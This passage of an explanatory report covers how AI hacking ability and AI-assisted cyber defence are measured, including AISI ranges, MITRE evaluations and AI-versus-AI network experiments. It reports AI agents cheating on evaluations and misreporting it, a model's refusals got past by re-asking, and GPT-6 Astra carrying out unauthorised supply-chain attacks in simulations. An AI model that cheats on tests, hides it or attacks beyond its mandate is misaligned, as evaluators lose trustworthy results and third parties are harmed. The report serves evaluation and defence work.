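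Asking the agents afterwards was not a reliable check, because they didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the shortcut, and in some cases an agent considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. More capable models did not cheat more often in AISI's tests, which suggests that a developer's training methods affect cheating more than a model's general ability does.

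Evaluators therefore have to read the records. Good places to start are runs that recover the hidden string after far fewer commands than any other, and commands sent to addresses outside the range. AISI reviews the records by hand before it publishes a result, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, its figures include no successful cheating. Manual review is slow and can fail. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

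For Zero Energy, AISI gave the agents no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up, and there was no planted solution to find. But without an intended route, it is harder to say what counts as a shortcut. The agents exploited the router fault, a mistake by the people who built the range. AISI counted those runs as solved and disclosed the fault. This seems fair, because the router was part of the network under attack and real companies make such mistakes too. Attacking the server running the simulation would have been cheating, even though that would also have exploited someone's mistake.

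### How long until anyone can run such a model

Many of these results describe models that only their developers can run, so the developers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. These controls don't work for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can often remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

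In July 2026 AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it measured in 2025. It gave the models 70 of its short tasks, with five attempts at each. On these, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many of them and only a few ranges.

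The measured ability of DeepSeek's V4-Pro depended heavily on the test. It matched a model released five months earlier on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, and AISI got past these refusals by asking again.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro. The extra attempts help only if some of them can finish the attack, rather than all stalling at the same step. For simple attacks on thousands of poorly protected targets, V4-Pro may well be more dangerous than Opus.

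The lag may change. AISI matched the open models with closed ones released before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump those two made. If the jump is hard to copy, the lag will grow. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 later in July and found that it trailed the leading US closed models.

Based on a lag of four to six months, Haigh expects open-weight models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027. Criminals could then run such a model on their own machines, and the credit union could no longer count on a developer to refuse the criminals' requests.

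## Measuring how well defences work

Once criminals can run a capable model on their own machines, an organisation has to rely on its own defences, so it needs to know how well they work. An attack either reaches its goal or doesn't, but a defence can succeed in several ways and can also do damage. For example, a credit union could protect its payments database by blocking an intruder at its website or by disconnecting its whole network, but disconnecting the network would also stop it from doing business.

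### One night on a copied network

Suppose the credit union's red team releases an AI agent at 10 pm on a 12-machine copy of the network, with one analyst on duty.

| Time | The agent | The defence |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 pm | Scans the website | No alert |
| 10:20 pm | Tries a known flaw in the website | A filter blocks it and raises an alert |
| 11:10 pm | Takes over a loan officer's computer with a stolen login | No alert |
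| 11:40 pm | Copies a stored password | No alert |
| 12:30 am | Takes over the file server | Software raises an alert, which nobody reads |
| 1:15 am | Searches the file server | The analyst reads the second alert |
| 1:50 am | Takes over the backup server | No alert |
| 2:30 am | Loses its connection | The analyst blocks the agent and shuts down the payments server until 6:30 am, in case the agent has reached it |

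The organisers can take seven measurements from this one night.

| Measure | How to count it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks prevented | Attacks that don't reach their goal | 1 of 1 |
| Techniques detected | Steps of the attack that raise an alert | 2 of 7 |
| Time to detect | From the first action until the defenders notice | 3 hours 15 minutes |
| Time to contain | From the first action until the defenders stop the attack | 4 hours 30 minutes |
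| Hosts lost | Machines that the attacker takes over | 3 of 12 |
| False alarms | Alerts about harmless activity | 38 of that night's 40 alerts |
| Harm done by the defence | Whatever the defenders break | 4 hours without payments |

Small choices in measurement can change these results a lot. An evaluator who stops the detection clock at the first alert would report 20 minutes, although nobody acted on that alert. Attacks that the defenders never notice have no detection time, so an average that leaves them out makes defenders who miss attacks look faster than they are. The organisers should record the detection time for these attacks as "longer than the test", as with people who run out of time in an uplift trial.

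False alarms matter because harmless activity vastly outnumbers attacks. Suppose the credit union's computers record 100,000 events a day, ten of them from an attack. A detector that flags 90 percent of the attack's events and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones would raise nine true alerts and about 100 false ones. Only about 8 percent of its alerts would be real, and the analyst might well stop reading them.

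### How MITRE tests security products

The best-known public tests of detection come from MITRE, the non-profit behind the ATT&CK catalogue, which has run them since 2018. Its staff choose one or two real criminal or spying groups, rebuild their attacks from public reports, and carry them out on a network where security companies have installed their products. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of test. In a detection test, nobody interrupts the attack, so MITRE can record how a product reacts to every step. In a protection test, the product may block the attack, and MITRE records the step at which it does so.

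Sophos, one of the companies that took part in 2025, describes the categories MITRE used that year. Suppose the attacker copies a stored password from the loan officer's computer. The result for that step is "None" if the product raises no alert, and "General" if the alert reports only that something is suspicious. The result is "Tactic" if the alert also identifies the attacker's purpose, stealing passwords, and "Technique" if it names the method, such as reading them from the computer's memory. MITRE marks steps it couldn't test as "Not Assessed".

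MITRE publishes these results step by step and doesn't combine them into a score. *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations*, an older MITRE Engenuity page about the programme, says that readers "will not find scores, rankings, or ratings". Trifiletti explains in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* that the aim is to let organisations find the tools that suit their own environments.

This is reasonable, because any total needs weights and buyers would disagree about them. Suppose one product detects 85 of 90 steps and raises 400 alerts, while another detects 70 and groups them into five alerts. A bank with 40 analysts might prefer the first, but the credit union, with one analyst at night, should probably buy the second.

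The drawback is that the companies then calculate their own scores. Shen and colleagues examined CrowdStrike's claim to have detected all 20 steps of one evaluation. Those 20 steps consisted of 174 smaller ones. The product raised an alarm for only 64 of these, or 37 percent. It recorded another 88 without raising an alarm and had no record of the remaining 22. A company can also score above 100 percent by counting detections instead of steps. In the same evaluation, 29 products made 7,350 detections, an average of about 253 each for 174 small steps.

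Sophos advertises "100% detection" of the 90 small steps in the 2025 evaluation, but according to a footnote, that result comes from the "Configuration Change" run, held after the company had a chance to adjust its product. IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR* calls the evaluations an open-book test because MITRE names the groups it will imitate months in advance and companies tune their products to match. A detection that appears only after an adjustment shows that the maker can set up the product to catch an attack it already knows about, but the credit union wants to know whether the product will catch an unannounced one.

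The number of alerts also varied widely between products in 2025. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET each raised only a handful per scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds. Many of those hundreds were low or medium priority, and a customer might never see them. MITRE also ran a test made up entirely of harmless activity, and Sophos, Cybereason and Cynet each blocked some of it. An official quoted by MITRE said that some products in the 2024 evaluation had higher false-positive rates than detection rates.

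In 2025, MITRE dropped one of its seven protection tests because the attack, which tampered with the links between login systems, was too hard to tell from legitimate administration. Analysts face the same problem in practice, which is one reason a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate.

### What a detection rate leaves out

Counting steps gives them all equal weight. Shen and colleagues object that some steps in an attack connect the others. A product that misses the loading of a malicious file may be unable to link everything that file does later to the original break-in, whereas missing a minor step does almost no harm. An alert at 11:10 pm could have let the credit union's analyst expel the agent much earlier, but an alert about the 10 pm scan would hardly have helped, since strangers scan websites all day.

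A technique can also have many variants. Picus, a company that sells attack simulations, ran more than 338 million of them on its customers' live systems in the first half of 2026. *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports results for several ways of stealing passwords with one well-known tool, Mimikatz. Defences blocked the most famous way 94 percent of the time. They blocked the tool 17 percent of the time when it took passwords from other places in memory, and 3 percent of the time when it read them from the Windows registry. A test that used only the famous variant would have given the credit union false confidence, and an AI attacker can easily try all three.

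Picus also found that defences blocked 69 percent of simulated actions overall but only 37 percent once the attacker was inside the network. The defences were good at stopping noisy actions, such as moving to another machine, but poor at stopping quiet ones, such as mapping the network. Picus profits from showing that defences have gaps, and it tested its own customers, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the difference between noisy and quiet actions is large, and it fits what the red teams in earlier sections experienced.

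MITRE's evaluations test software without the staff who would use it. In the test that CISA described, the software raised an alert but nobody read it. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that CISA's red teams later took over the login systems of two more organisations, and that only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. A buyer can use MITRE's results to see what a product can detect, but has to run a red team test to learn how its own staff will respond.

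Fewer companies now take part in MITRE's test. In *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, Poireault (2026) counts 30 participants in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew in 2025. MITRE's chief technology officer conceded that the test may have become too hard. Companies that expect to do badly have a reason to stay away, so the results from the remaining 11 may make the industry's defences look better than they are.

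Several companies, including Palo Alto Networks, have joined a new British programme called PIVOT, run by the testing firm SE Labs. Its testers imitate known attackers and follow each attack to the end. They distinguish products that stop an attack before it does serious harm from those that detect the attacker but allow the attack to continue. SE Labs expects to publish results in January 2027.

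### The same attack with and without the defence

None of the seven measurements shows what the defence achieved, because none records what would have happened without it. Suppose the agent fails to reach the payments database in eight of ten runs with the analyst on duty. She may have stopped it, or the database's password may have been too strong. The organisers can find out by running the same agent ten times with nobody on duty.

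If s₀ is the attacker's success rate without the defence and s₁ the rate with it, the defence prevents a share 1 − s₁/s₀ of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If the agent succeeds in eight of ten runs without the analyst and two of ten with her, she prevents 75 percent. If it succeeds in two of ten either way, she prevents none, although 80 percent of the attacks fail when she is defending.

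The two sets of runs must differ only in the defence, but in the first detailed experiments with AI defenders they also differed in other ways that changed the results.

### Three ways of placing an AI defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) pitted AI attackers against AI defenders on several simulated networks. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a much smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers. Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, employs many of the researchers.

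On two of the networks, one with six machines and one with 30, the attacker had 60 minutes to collect hidden strings, or flags. The researchers placed the defenders in three ways. They put a single agent on one machine that the attacker seemed likely to pass through, or a separate agent on every machine, or a single agent at a central point with full control of all the machines. These are the results with Opus 4.6 defending:

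| Defence | Flags lost, 6 machines | Flags lost, 30 machines | Cost of the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 | – |
| One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 | $2 to $10 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | $11 and $63 |
| One central agent | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | $3 and $1 |

The agent on a single machine did little good, because the attacker went round it. On the small network it secured one web server within five minutes, but the attacker broke into the other through the same flaw. On the large network the researchers placed the agent in three positions, and in one of them the attacker took 21 flags, one more than with no defender.

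The large network also shows why the undefended run matters. In one position, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit the defender with denying the attacker 33 percent of the flags. But the defender had prevented nothing, because the attacker also missed 33 percent in the undefended run, where it never found the route to the last ten machines.

Neither the central agent nor the agents on every machine lost any flags, and the central one cost less than $3. But both defences relied partly on firewall rules that refuse connections by default, and the researchers report that on the large network these rules made every server unreachable. The scoring counted flags and did not penalise defenders for cutting off customers, so a complete shutdown would have earned full marks. The Cyber Grand Challenge and Locked Shields avoided this mistake by scoring defenders on whether their systems kept working.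 Until somebody repeats the experiment with simulated customers, the result is best read as proof that an AI agent can lock down a small network within minutes.

### Sixteen machines lost, then none

The researchers then moved to two larger networks from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies exercises to armed forces and governments. The defender received a map of the network, administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start. The attacker had to discover everything itself, and its score was the number of machines it took over completely.

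One scenario, a military intelligence exercise, simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency. The attacker eventually took 16 machines when there was no defender, but none when Opus 4.6 was defending. The defender used its head start to remove malware that the exercise designers had left behind and to add 17 firewall rules. It detected the attacker 32 minutes after the attack began and contained it at 48 minutes. The attacker tried to get back in for six more hours and failed.

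Comparing 16 captured machines with zero exaggerates the defender's effect, because the attacker took about 48 hours over several sessions to capture the 16, while the run against the defender lasted less than seven hours. A fairer comparison is with the individual undefended sessions of 4 to 11.5 hours, in which the attacker held three to eight machines. The defender probably helped, but one run isn't enough to measure by how much.

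A run with the smaller model casts more doubt on the result. With alias2-mini defending, the attacker again took nothing. But the defender put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the network's firewalls, watched the wrong part of the network, and never noticed the attack. Strong passwords and limits on login attempts, in place from the start, kept the attacker out. Judged only by the outcome, the defender would have had a perfect record despite doing almost nothing useful.

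The other scenario simulated a technology company. The researchers ran the attack twice without a defender. In one run the attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines it found, in just over four hours. In the other it took over only six, partly because some of the workstations crashed. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker again took over six machines, which is 45 percent fewer than in the first of these runs but no fewer than in the second. It needed about 12 hours, roughly three times as long as when it took over 11 machines, and this delay is better evidence that the defender helped.

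The defender lost this second network through an oversight that a tired human might make. The defender changed every password in the company's main login system but left the factory password on the network monitoring software, which had recorded the commands used to set the new passwords. The attacker logged in to that software, read an administrator's new password and took control.

### Noticing an attacker without stopping it

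On the company network, the smaller defender, alias2-mini, detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took about two hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe this as ten times faster, but by their own figures it is about six times faster. Alias2-mini also removed malware that Opus 4.6 had overlooked.

The defender still lost 11 of 13 machines, the same number as were lost with no defender. It launched 66 agents in parallel, mostly on work unrelated to the attack, and changed none of the passwords the attacker was using. Four hours in, one of its agents tried to tighten security on the defender's own machine by switching off password logins. The agent hadn't set up another way to log in, so the defender was locked out for the rest of the exercise.

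Detecting an attack quickly helps only if a response follows. An organisation that pays for a product because it raises alerts in 20 minutes should also measure how long its staff then take to disable an account, and whether that account was the attacker's only way in. If the credit union's agent needs five hours to reach the payments database, an analyst who notices after two hours and acts within ten minutes is more useful than software that notices in one minute but cannot act.

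### Twenty runs on two networks

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on the same two networks. The researchers instructed Opus 4.6 to imitate five government-backed hacking groups, three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean. Each imitated group attacked each network once against each defender, for 20 runs in total. The defenders again had a 30-minute head start, and the attackers then had about five and a half hours.

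Balassone and colleagues count all ten runs on the company network as wins for the attacker, which took over between two and 12 machines, and all ten on the military network as successful defences or stalemates. Neither the group that the attacker imitated nor the choice of defender changed this pattern, and they conclude that the layout of the network decided the outcome. The military network separates its parts strictly, while an intruder on the company network can move around easily.

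That conclusion goes further than the evidence allows. The gap between these two networks, ten wins against none, is far too large to be luck, but they also differed in their passwords and in which factory settings remained, and two networks are too few to tell which differences mattered. The researchers could test the explanation by dividing the company network into separate parts, changing nothing else and repeating the runs.

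The win-or-lose scoring also doesn't measure how much damage the defenders prevented. On the company network, the attackers took an average of 4.6 machines from Opus 4.6 and 9.8 from alias2-mini, the smaller model, which did worse against all five groups. If the two models were equally good, one of them would do worse against all five groups about once in 16 experiments, so this result is suggestive but not conclusive.

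The scoring is also shaky in borderline cases. In one run on the company network, the attacker took over two machines, both firewalls, and the researchers counted it as a win for the attacker. In a run on the military network, the attacker also took over two machines, but the researchers counted it as a successful defence because the break-in came after the defender's session had ended.

Detection time was again a poor guide to the result. The fastest detection came after about eight minutes, but the attacker in that run still took all 12 machines, including the defender's own. Changing the factory passwords on the security tools before the attack began helped most. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, the attacker took over Velociraptor, a program security staff use to run commands on a company's computers. The attacker's commands then looked like ordinary administration. Changing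 these passwords is an inexpensive precaution for the credit union, and the case for it holds whatever caused the split between the networks.

Balassone and colleagues declare no competing interests, but many of them work for Alias Robotics, which sells alias2-mini as a defensive model, and one works for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the networks. They have an interest in the finding that a small model matched a leading one "strategically", which is the finding their own count of lost machines supports least. Both papers do report the smaller model's failures in detail. An outside team should repeat the work, preferably on networks that neither company built.

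### Do AI attackers or AI defenders have the edge?

An earlier study by Balassone and colleagues set AI attackers and defenders against each other in hacking contests where each side guards its own machines and attacks the other's. According to a summary by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the study found no statistically significant difference between the agents' performance in attack and in defence. As with RAND's trial, that doesn't prove there was no difference. Nobody can repeat the study in the same setting, because Hack The Box has closed the service that hosted the contests.

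Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that a range with AI defenders will stay difficult as models improve, because attackers and defenders benefit from the same advances. However, they used only one leading model, Opus 4.6, as an attacker, so they have not shown that the balance holds from one generation of models to the next. Repeating the runs with a newer model on both sides would test this. Opus 4.6 is well behind the models that broke into AISI's hardened range in late 2026, and a defence that stopped it may not stop those models.

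NATO's Locked Shields exercise would be a good place to test AI tools for human defenders, since every blue team protects the same systems. Dijk and colleagues have explored using language models to automate blue team work there. If the organisers gave AI tools to a random half of the teams, they could compare outages, stolen data and response times between the two groups.

### Finding and patching flaws

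Defenders can also use AI to remove weaknesses before an attack. DARPA measured this in its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that searched real open-source programs for flaws and wrote patches without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in the programs. In the final in August 2025, the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

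Planting flaws lets the evaluators see which ones the systems missed. However, planted flaws may be easier or stranger than real ones.

In 2026 the UK government used leading AI models to search its own published code for real flaws. UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes weekly sessions in which staff from nine public bodies built their own tools around the models, with help from AISI and the NCSC. In a month they identified 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, about £32 per finding. The teams have fixed all the critical findings and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

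One of the flaws was in the automation around a major digital service. An outsider could post a specially written comment on a proposed code change, and the automation would run any commands in it. An attacker could then have stolen the automation's passwords and perhaps altered the service's code.

The trial is good evidence that the models find serious flaws in code that has already passed review, but it is less useful for measuring how well they perform. The government hasn't published how many of the models' suggestions were wrong or how many hours people spent checking them, and the £13,000 excludes staff costs. The government says the models traced flaws across several connected services, which ordinary scanning tools can't do, but it hasn't said how many flaws those tools would have found alone in the same month. The share of flaws the models found is also unknown, because nobody knows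 how many remain in the code.

The second phase will include unpublished code and more models. It would cost little to plant 20 flaws in copies of the code, run the ordinary scanners and the AI tools separately on each copy, and log the time people spend on each finding.

### What nobody has measured

The biggest gap is testing stealthy attacks against a skilled human team. The AI attackers in these experiments were noisy. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told theirs to move slowly and blend in with normal traffic, but it scanned ports and guessed thousands of passwords, and they think their results probably overstate how well the defenders detect attacks. Even the imitations of Russian and North Korean groups known for hiding their tracks made no attempt to disguise their traffic or erase evidence, though several hid by accident when they took over Velociraptor. AISI's hardened range had no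 security team. Help Net Security notes that AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who might know when to avoid attracting attention.

Another problem is that the defender started half an hour before the attacker in all these runs. In the experiment with the five imitated groups, changing passwords during that half hour was the most valuable thing the defender did. Real defenders often start work after the intruder is inside, and the researchers haven't tested that case.

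The experiments also provide little evidence of how much an AI defender would disrupt an organisation's ordinary work. The defenders in the imitation experiment caused several accidents, including locking themselves out and leaving a password in a readable file. If an agent disables a legitimate account once a week, the credit union will switch the agent off long before an attack.

One exercise could address all three gaps. The credit union would build a copy of its network with simulated staff and customers, and an experienced security team would guard it for four weeks without knowing which nights the attacks would come. On some nights an AI agent would attack, on others a professional red team would, and on most nights nobody would. Some attacks would begin before the security team's first shift. The nights without attacks would show how many false alarms the team raises and how much ordinary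 business it interrupts. Comparing the agent's results with the red team's would show whether the agent is harder to catch than human attackers.

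## Turning findings into repairs

An exercise makes an organisation safer only if somebody repairs the weaknesses it uncovers. The managers in CISA's case knew their web software was outdated but left it running. European banks must follow a fixed sequence of steps after an attack, and the credit union can copy it.

### From two reports to one plan

The European Union regulation on threat-led tests gives the red team four weeks after the attack to write its report, which the control team passes to the blue team. Within ten weeks of the attack's end, the blue team must deliver a report and both teams must have replayed the attack together. Once the regulator has checked the two reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. If the regulator takes a month, the plan is due about five months after the attack ended.

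Five months is too long to leave a dangerous flaw unrepaired, so the ECB lets the control team start urgent repairs during the test, in consultation with the test manager. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* lets a firm fix serious flaws that the threat intelligence provider finds. The testers can then act as if the flaw were still there, so the repair doesn't take away a way in.

The red report describes the routes that failed as well as those that worked, and lists every leg-up. For each step of the attack, the blue report gives what the defenders detected and the log entries that prove it. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), the blue report also records where the defenders disagree with the red team. The defenders read the red report before writing their own, so they may come to believe they noticed more than they did. The credit union's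 analysts should therefore write down what they noticed before they see the red team's account.

One invented finding from the credit union's red team test might pass through these stages as follows. The red team reports that it found an administrator's password in a script on the loan officer's computer on day nine and used it to log in to the file server on day twelve, and that nobody noticed.

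The blue team's report has no entry for day nine, but the team disputes the claim about day twelve. An alert did appear, and an analyst closed it because that administrator was allowed to use the server. During the replay, the red team points out that the login came from a loan officer's computer, which no administrator ever uses. The alert didn't show this. The analyst made a sensible decision with the information he had, so the credit union needs a better alert, and retraining him would achieve little.

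Next the teams rank the three weaknesses in the red team's report. The email filter let a malicious attachment through, the script contained a password, and a second password on the file server opened the payments database. The database access is the most severe, but the two password weaknesses share a root cause, because the IT staff write passwords into scripts when they have nowhere safe to keep them. A password vault, software that stores passwords and supplies them to approved programs, would have removed two steps of the attack.

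The ECB's *TIBER-EU Remediation Plan Guidance* (2025) makes the same point about patches: a bank must patch the systems that the testers exploited and also strengthen its patching process. It wants one manager to own the whole plan and a named owner for each finding. The credit union's plan for the script might look like this:

| Repair | Owner | Deadline | Proof that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
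| Change the password | Head of IT | 2 days | The old password fails on every server |
| Delete it from the 140 computers that have the script | Support manager | 2 weeks | A search of all 140 finds no copy |
| Show the source computer in login alerts | Security manager | 1 month | An analyst stops a repeat of the day-twelve login |
| Move all script passwords into a vault | Head of IT | 4 months | A search finds no passwords in scripts |

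The European plan must also state the risk of leaving each weakness alone and, where relevant, the risk of repairing it. The nightly backup uses the same administrator account, so changing the password could stop the backups without anyone noticing. The head of IT should change the password on the account and in the backup settings at the same time, then check the next morning that the backup ran.

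A bank may reasonably postpone fixing a finding if it can justify the decision, for example because the repair would cost far more than it is worth. But the organisation CISA assessed got into trouble this way, and CISA concluded that its leaders had misjudged both how likely an attack through the old software was and how much harm it could do. The credit union should therefore give each accepted risk an expiry date, on which a named manager has to defend the decision again.

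The last stage is a retest, which is not on the European list of what a repair plan must contain. In the invented case, a search finds the password on three laptops that were switched off when the IT staff deleted it from the other computers. Checking only ten computers chosen at random would have had an 80 percent chance of missing all three, so it is worth searching every machine. The red team should also repeat the login on a day the analysts don't expect.

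### Whether findings get fixed

In March 2020 the US Defense Department's Inspector General published a follow-up audit of what the department had done about weaknesses found by its cyber red teams. The same office, now also called DoW OIG, lists that audit among eleven reports since 2019 that found problems with how the department handles known flaws (DoW OIG, 2026). A twelfth report found good practice.

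Together the reports made 41 recommendations on these problems, and by June 2026 the department had carried out 35 of them (85 percent) to the auditors' satisfaction. That figure covers all the reports, so it doesn't show what share of the red teams' findings the department fixed. Problems can also return after a recommendation is completed. In 2026 the auditors still found that the Air Force didn't always repair critical flaws. In another case, contractors that held military data had left flaws open although their contracts required repairs.

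The Bank of England's annual summaries of its CBEST tests show a similar pattern. The *2023 CBEST Thematic* (2023) reports that testers found passwords in easily accessible places, poorly divided networks, accounts with too many rights, gaps in monitoring, and job adverts that gave away technical details. All five appeared again in the *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024) and the 2025 edition. The 2023 summary had already described weak network security as "a recurring issue".

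The repeated findings suggest that three years of published warnings haven't removed these mistakes from the sector. They don't prove that the tested firms ignored their reports, because the Bank of England tests different firms from year to year. Red teams may have been finding these mistakes at the firms tested in 2025 for the first time. The Bank of England partly blames quick fixes that leave the underlying weakness in place, such as deleting one exposed password.

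British regulators probably have better evidence, because they track each firm's repairs for six to twelve months or longer and require the firm to confirm when it has finished each one. If they published the share of repairs finished on time, and how many of those held up in the firm's next test, outsiders could judge whether the programme works.

### Sharing lessons without sharing the attack

Brundage and colleagues asked how an organisation could warn others vulnerable to the same attack without showing attackers how to carry it out. The right channel for the warning depends on what the red team found.

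A public advisory can describe ordinary security mistakes in detail. CISA wrote its account with the organisation it had tested, left out the organisation's name, and described the attack step by step. Defenders anywhere could check for the same mistakes, while criminals learned little because the red team had mostly used public tools and familiar methods. Publishing that much detail would be dangerous if an AI agent had found a new way past a common login system.

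If the flaw is in a product, the red team should tell the maker first, as Irregular did with the flaws that GPT-6 Astra found. But criminals' AI agents, like the system Google found, can work out the flaw from its patch, so telling the maker protects customers only if they install the patch quickly.

Some new attacks exploit the way many organisations set up their systems, so no software maker can patch them. Confidential groups are a sensible place to share warnings about these attacks. In Britain, companies and the government do this through a service called CISP. Each extra member makes a leak more likely, but a small credit union that hasn't joined doesn't get the warnings.

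Sector-wide summaries like the Bank of England's reach everybody and are the safest to publish. Testers remove staff names, server names and commands from their reports before the regulator sees them, so even a leak from the regulator would give attackers little to work with. But the summaries are vague, and an engineer who reads that networks were poorly divided still has to work out whether hers is. Redaction creates a similar problem in the US. MeriTalk reports that the public version of the Air Force audit, which covered five bases, leaves out the specific flaws.

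Much of what Brundage and colleagues wanted to learn can be used to warn defenders without revealing how to break in. Examples are an attack's success rate, the hours it took and the number of hints a beginner needed.

### Who should run and pay for exercises

They also asked who should run the exercises and what would induce them to do it. Each candidate has an interest in the result.

| Who is in charge | Who pays | Conflict of interest |
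|---|---|---|
| A regulator that makes tests compulsory | The tested firm | The firm wants a reassuring report, and the testers want more work from the firm |
| A government institute | Taxpayers | It needs AI developers' cooperation, and an intelligence agency may prefer to keep a flaw secret |
| An AI developer | The developer | A low score makes a model easier to release, and a high score advertises it |
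| The tested organisation | The organisation | Managers can keep embarrassing systems out of the test |

Regulators have done the most to control these conflicts. The Bank of England's guide lists several ways a firm might cheat: leaving out weak systems, tipping off the defenders, changing the final report or putting pressure on the testers. The testers have to report such behaviour to the regulator, and the firm has to report dishonest testers to CREST, the body that accredits them. A tester who reports a client will probably lose the client, so this duty may not be very effective. Changing testers is a better safeguard because it doesn't rely on testers reporting their clients. The Bank strongly encourages firms to use a different company for each test and asks for an explanation if they don't.

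The European regulation deals with a different conflict. It bars the people who gather intelligence for a test from also defending the bank, and requires them to work separately from the red team if one company supplies both. Firms may also hide problems from an authority that can punish them. One remedy would be to keep the bank's supervisors out of the test, as the ECB's framework allows national authorities to do. The framework also describes the test as a learning experience and says any follow-up should respect that.

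Compulsory tests don't reach most small organisations. Britain introduced a related scheme, STAR-FS, in 2024 for a wider range of financial firms, and CISA tests organisations that ask. Neither is meant to answer general questions, such as how much AI helps a beginner. AI developers are well placed to answer those because they have access to models without safeguards and to records of misuse, but they also have the most to gain from a particular answer.

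A sensible way to divide the costs is by who benefits. Organisations should pay to test their own systems, under a regulator's rules where a failure would harm others. Governments should pay for experiments whose results help everybody. Developers should supply the models without safeguards, but they shouldn't choose the tests or decide which results to publish.

### Testing between full exercises

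A European bank that finished a test in late 2025 may not face another until late 2028. If either trend that AISI measured continued for those three years, the length of task that AI attackers can complete would grow by a factor of 20 to 200. Help Net Security reports that in December 2026 the NCSC's Peter Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

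The findings in an old test report go out of date at different rates. If analysts ignored alerts in 2025, that is still worth fixing. Judgements about likelihood go out of date much faster, such as the judgement that a flaw can be left open because only an expert could exploit it. The credit union should therefore start its review with the risks it has accepted.

Haigh also wants organisations to install patches within hours instead of days, and a test every three years can't show whether they do. The case for continuous automated testing is based on gaps like this. In CISA's test, somebody had switched off an important alert. If that can happen on any day, the alert would stay off for an average of 18 months before a test held every three years found it, while a weekly check would find it in three or four days.

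AI also makes frequent testing easier. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said the government was using AI to find flaws that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to uncover (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*). Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC imagines defenders relying on red and blue AI agents.

The objection about cost is stronger when it includes the work of checking and repairing what the software finds. Suppose an agent sends the credit union 60 findings a week and each takes half an hour to check, or 30 hours in total. If 20 of them are real and the IT staff can fix eight a week, the backlog grows by 12 a week, or more than 600 a year. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) warns that finding flaws with AI is useful only to organisations that can filter out false positives, set priorities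 and fix whole classes of flaw. The credit union should therefore match the amount of testing to the number of repairs it can make, and test the systems around its payments database first.

Alert fatigue is a harder problem. If 30 alerts a day come from tests, analysts will learn to assume that any alert is a test. Software could confirm that each test alert fired and remove it before anyone reads it, but it would then also hide an intruder who imitated the test. The software should therefore recognise tests only by a secret code that changes with each run, not by the tool or computer involved. A few test alerts a month should still reach the analysts unannounced, to check that they respond.

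Automated tests can also break live systems. A fixed script that copies a dummy file does the same thing every time, but an AI agent chooses its own actions. AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. NCSC New Zealand recommends giving an AI that searches for flaws only the access it needs, preferably in a test environment, and warns that using an outside AI service may send source code to the service's supplier.

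These objections are good reasons to divide the work. Fixed scripts can run harmless versions of known techniques on the live network every week. AI agents can search a copy of the network whenever the credit union changes something important or a much stronger model comes out. Neither will show whether a loan officer opens an attachment or a manager makes a good decision at 2 am, so the credit union still needs covert tests by people.

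Three years is a reasonable maximum gap between covert tests for an organisation whose systems hardly change, but the date of the next test should also depend on events. British regulators can already ask for a CBEST after a real incident. They could also ask for one when AI agents start to break into cyber ranges that resemble supervised firms' networks.
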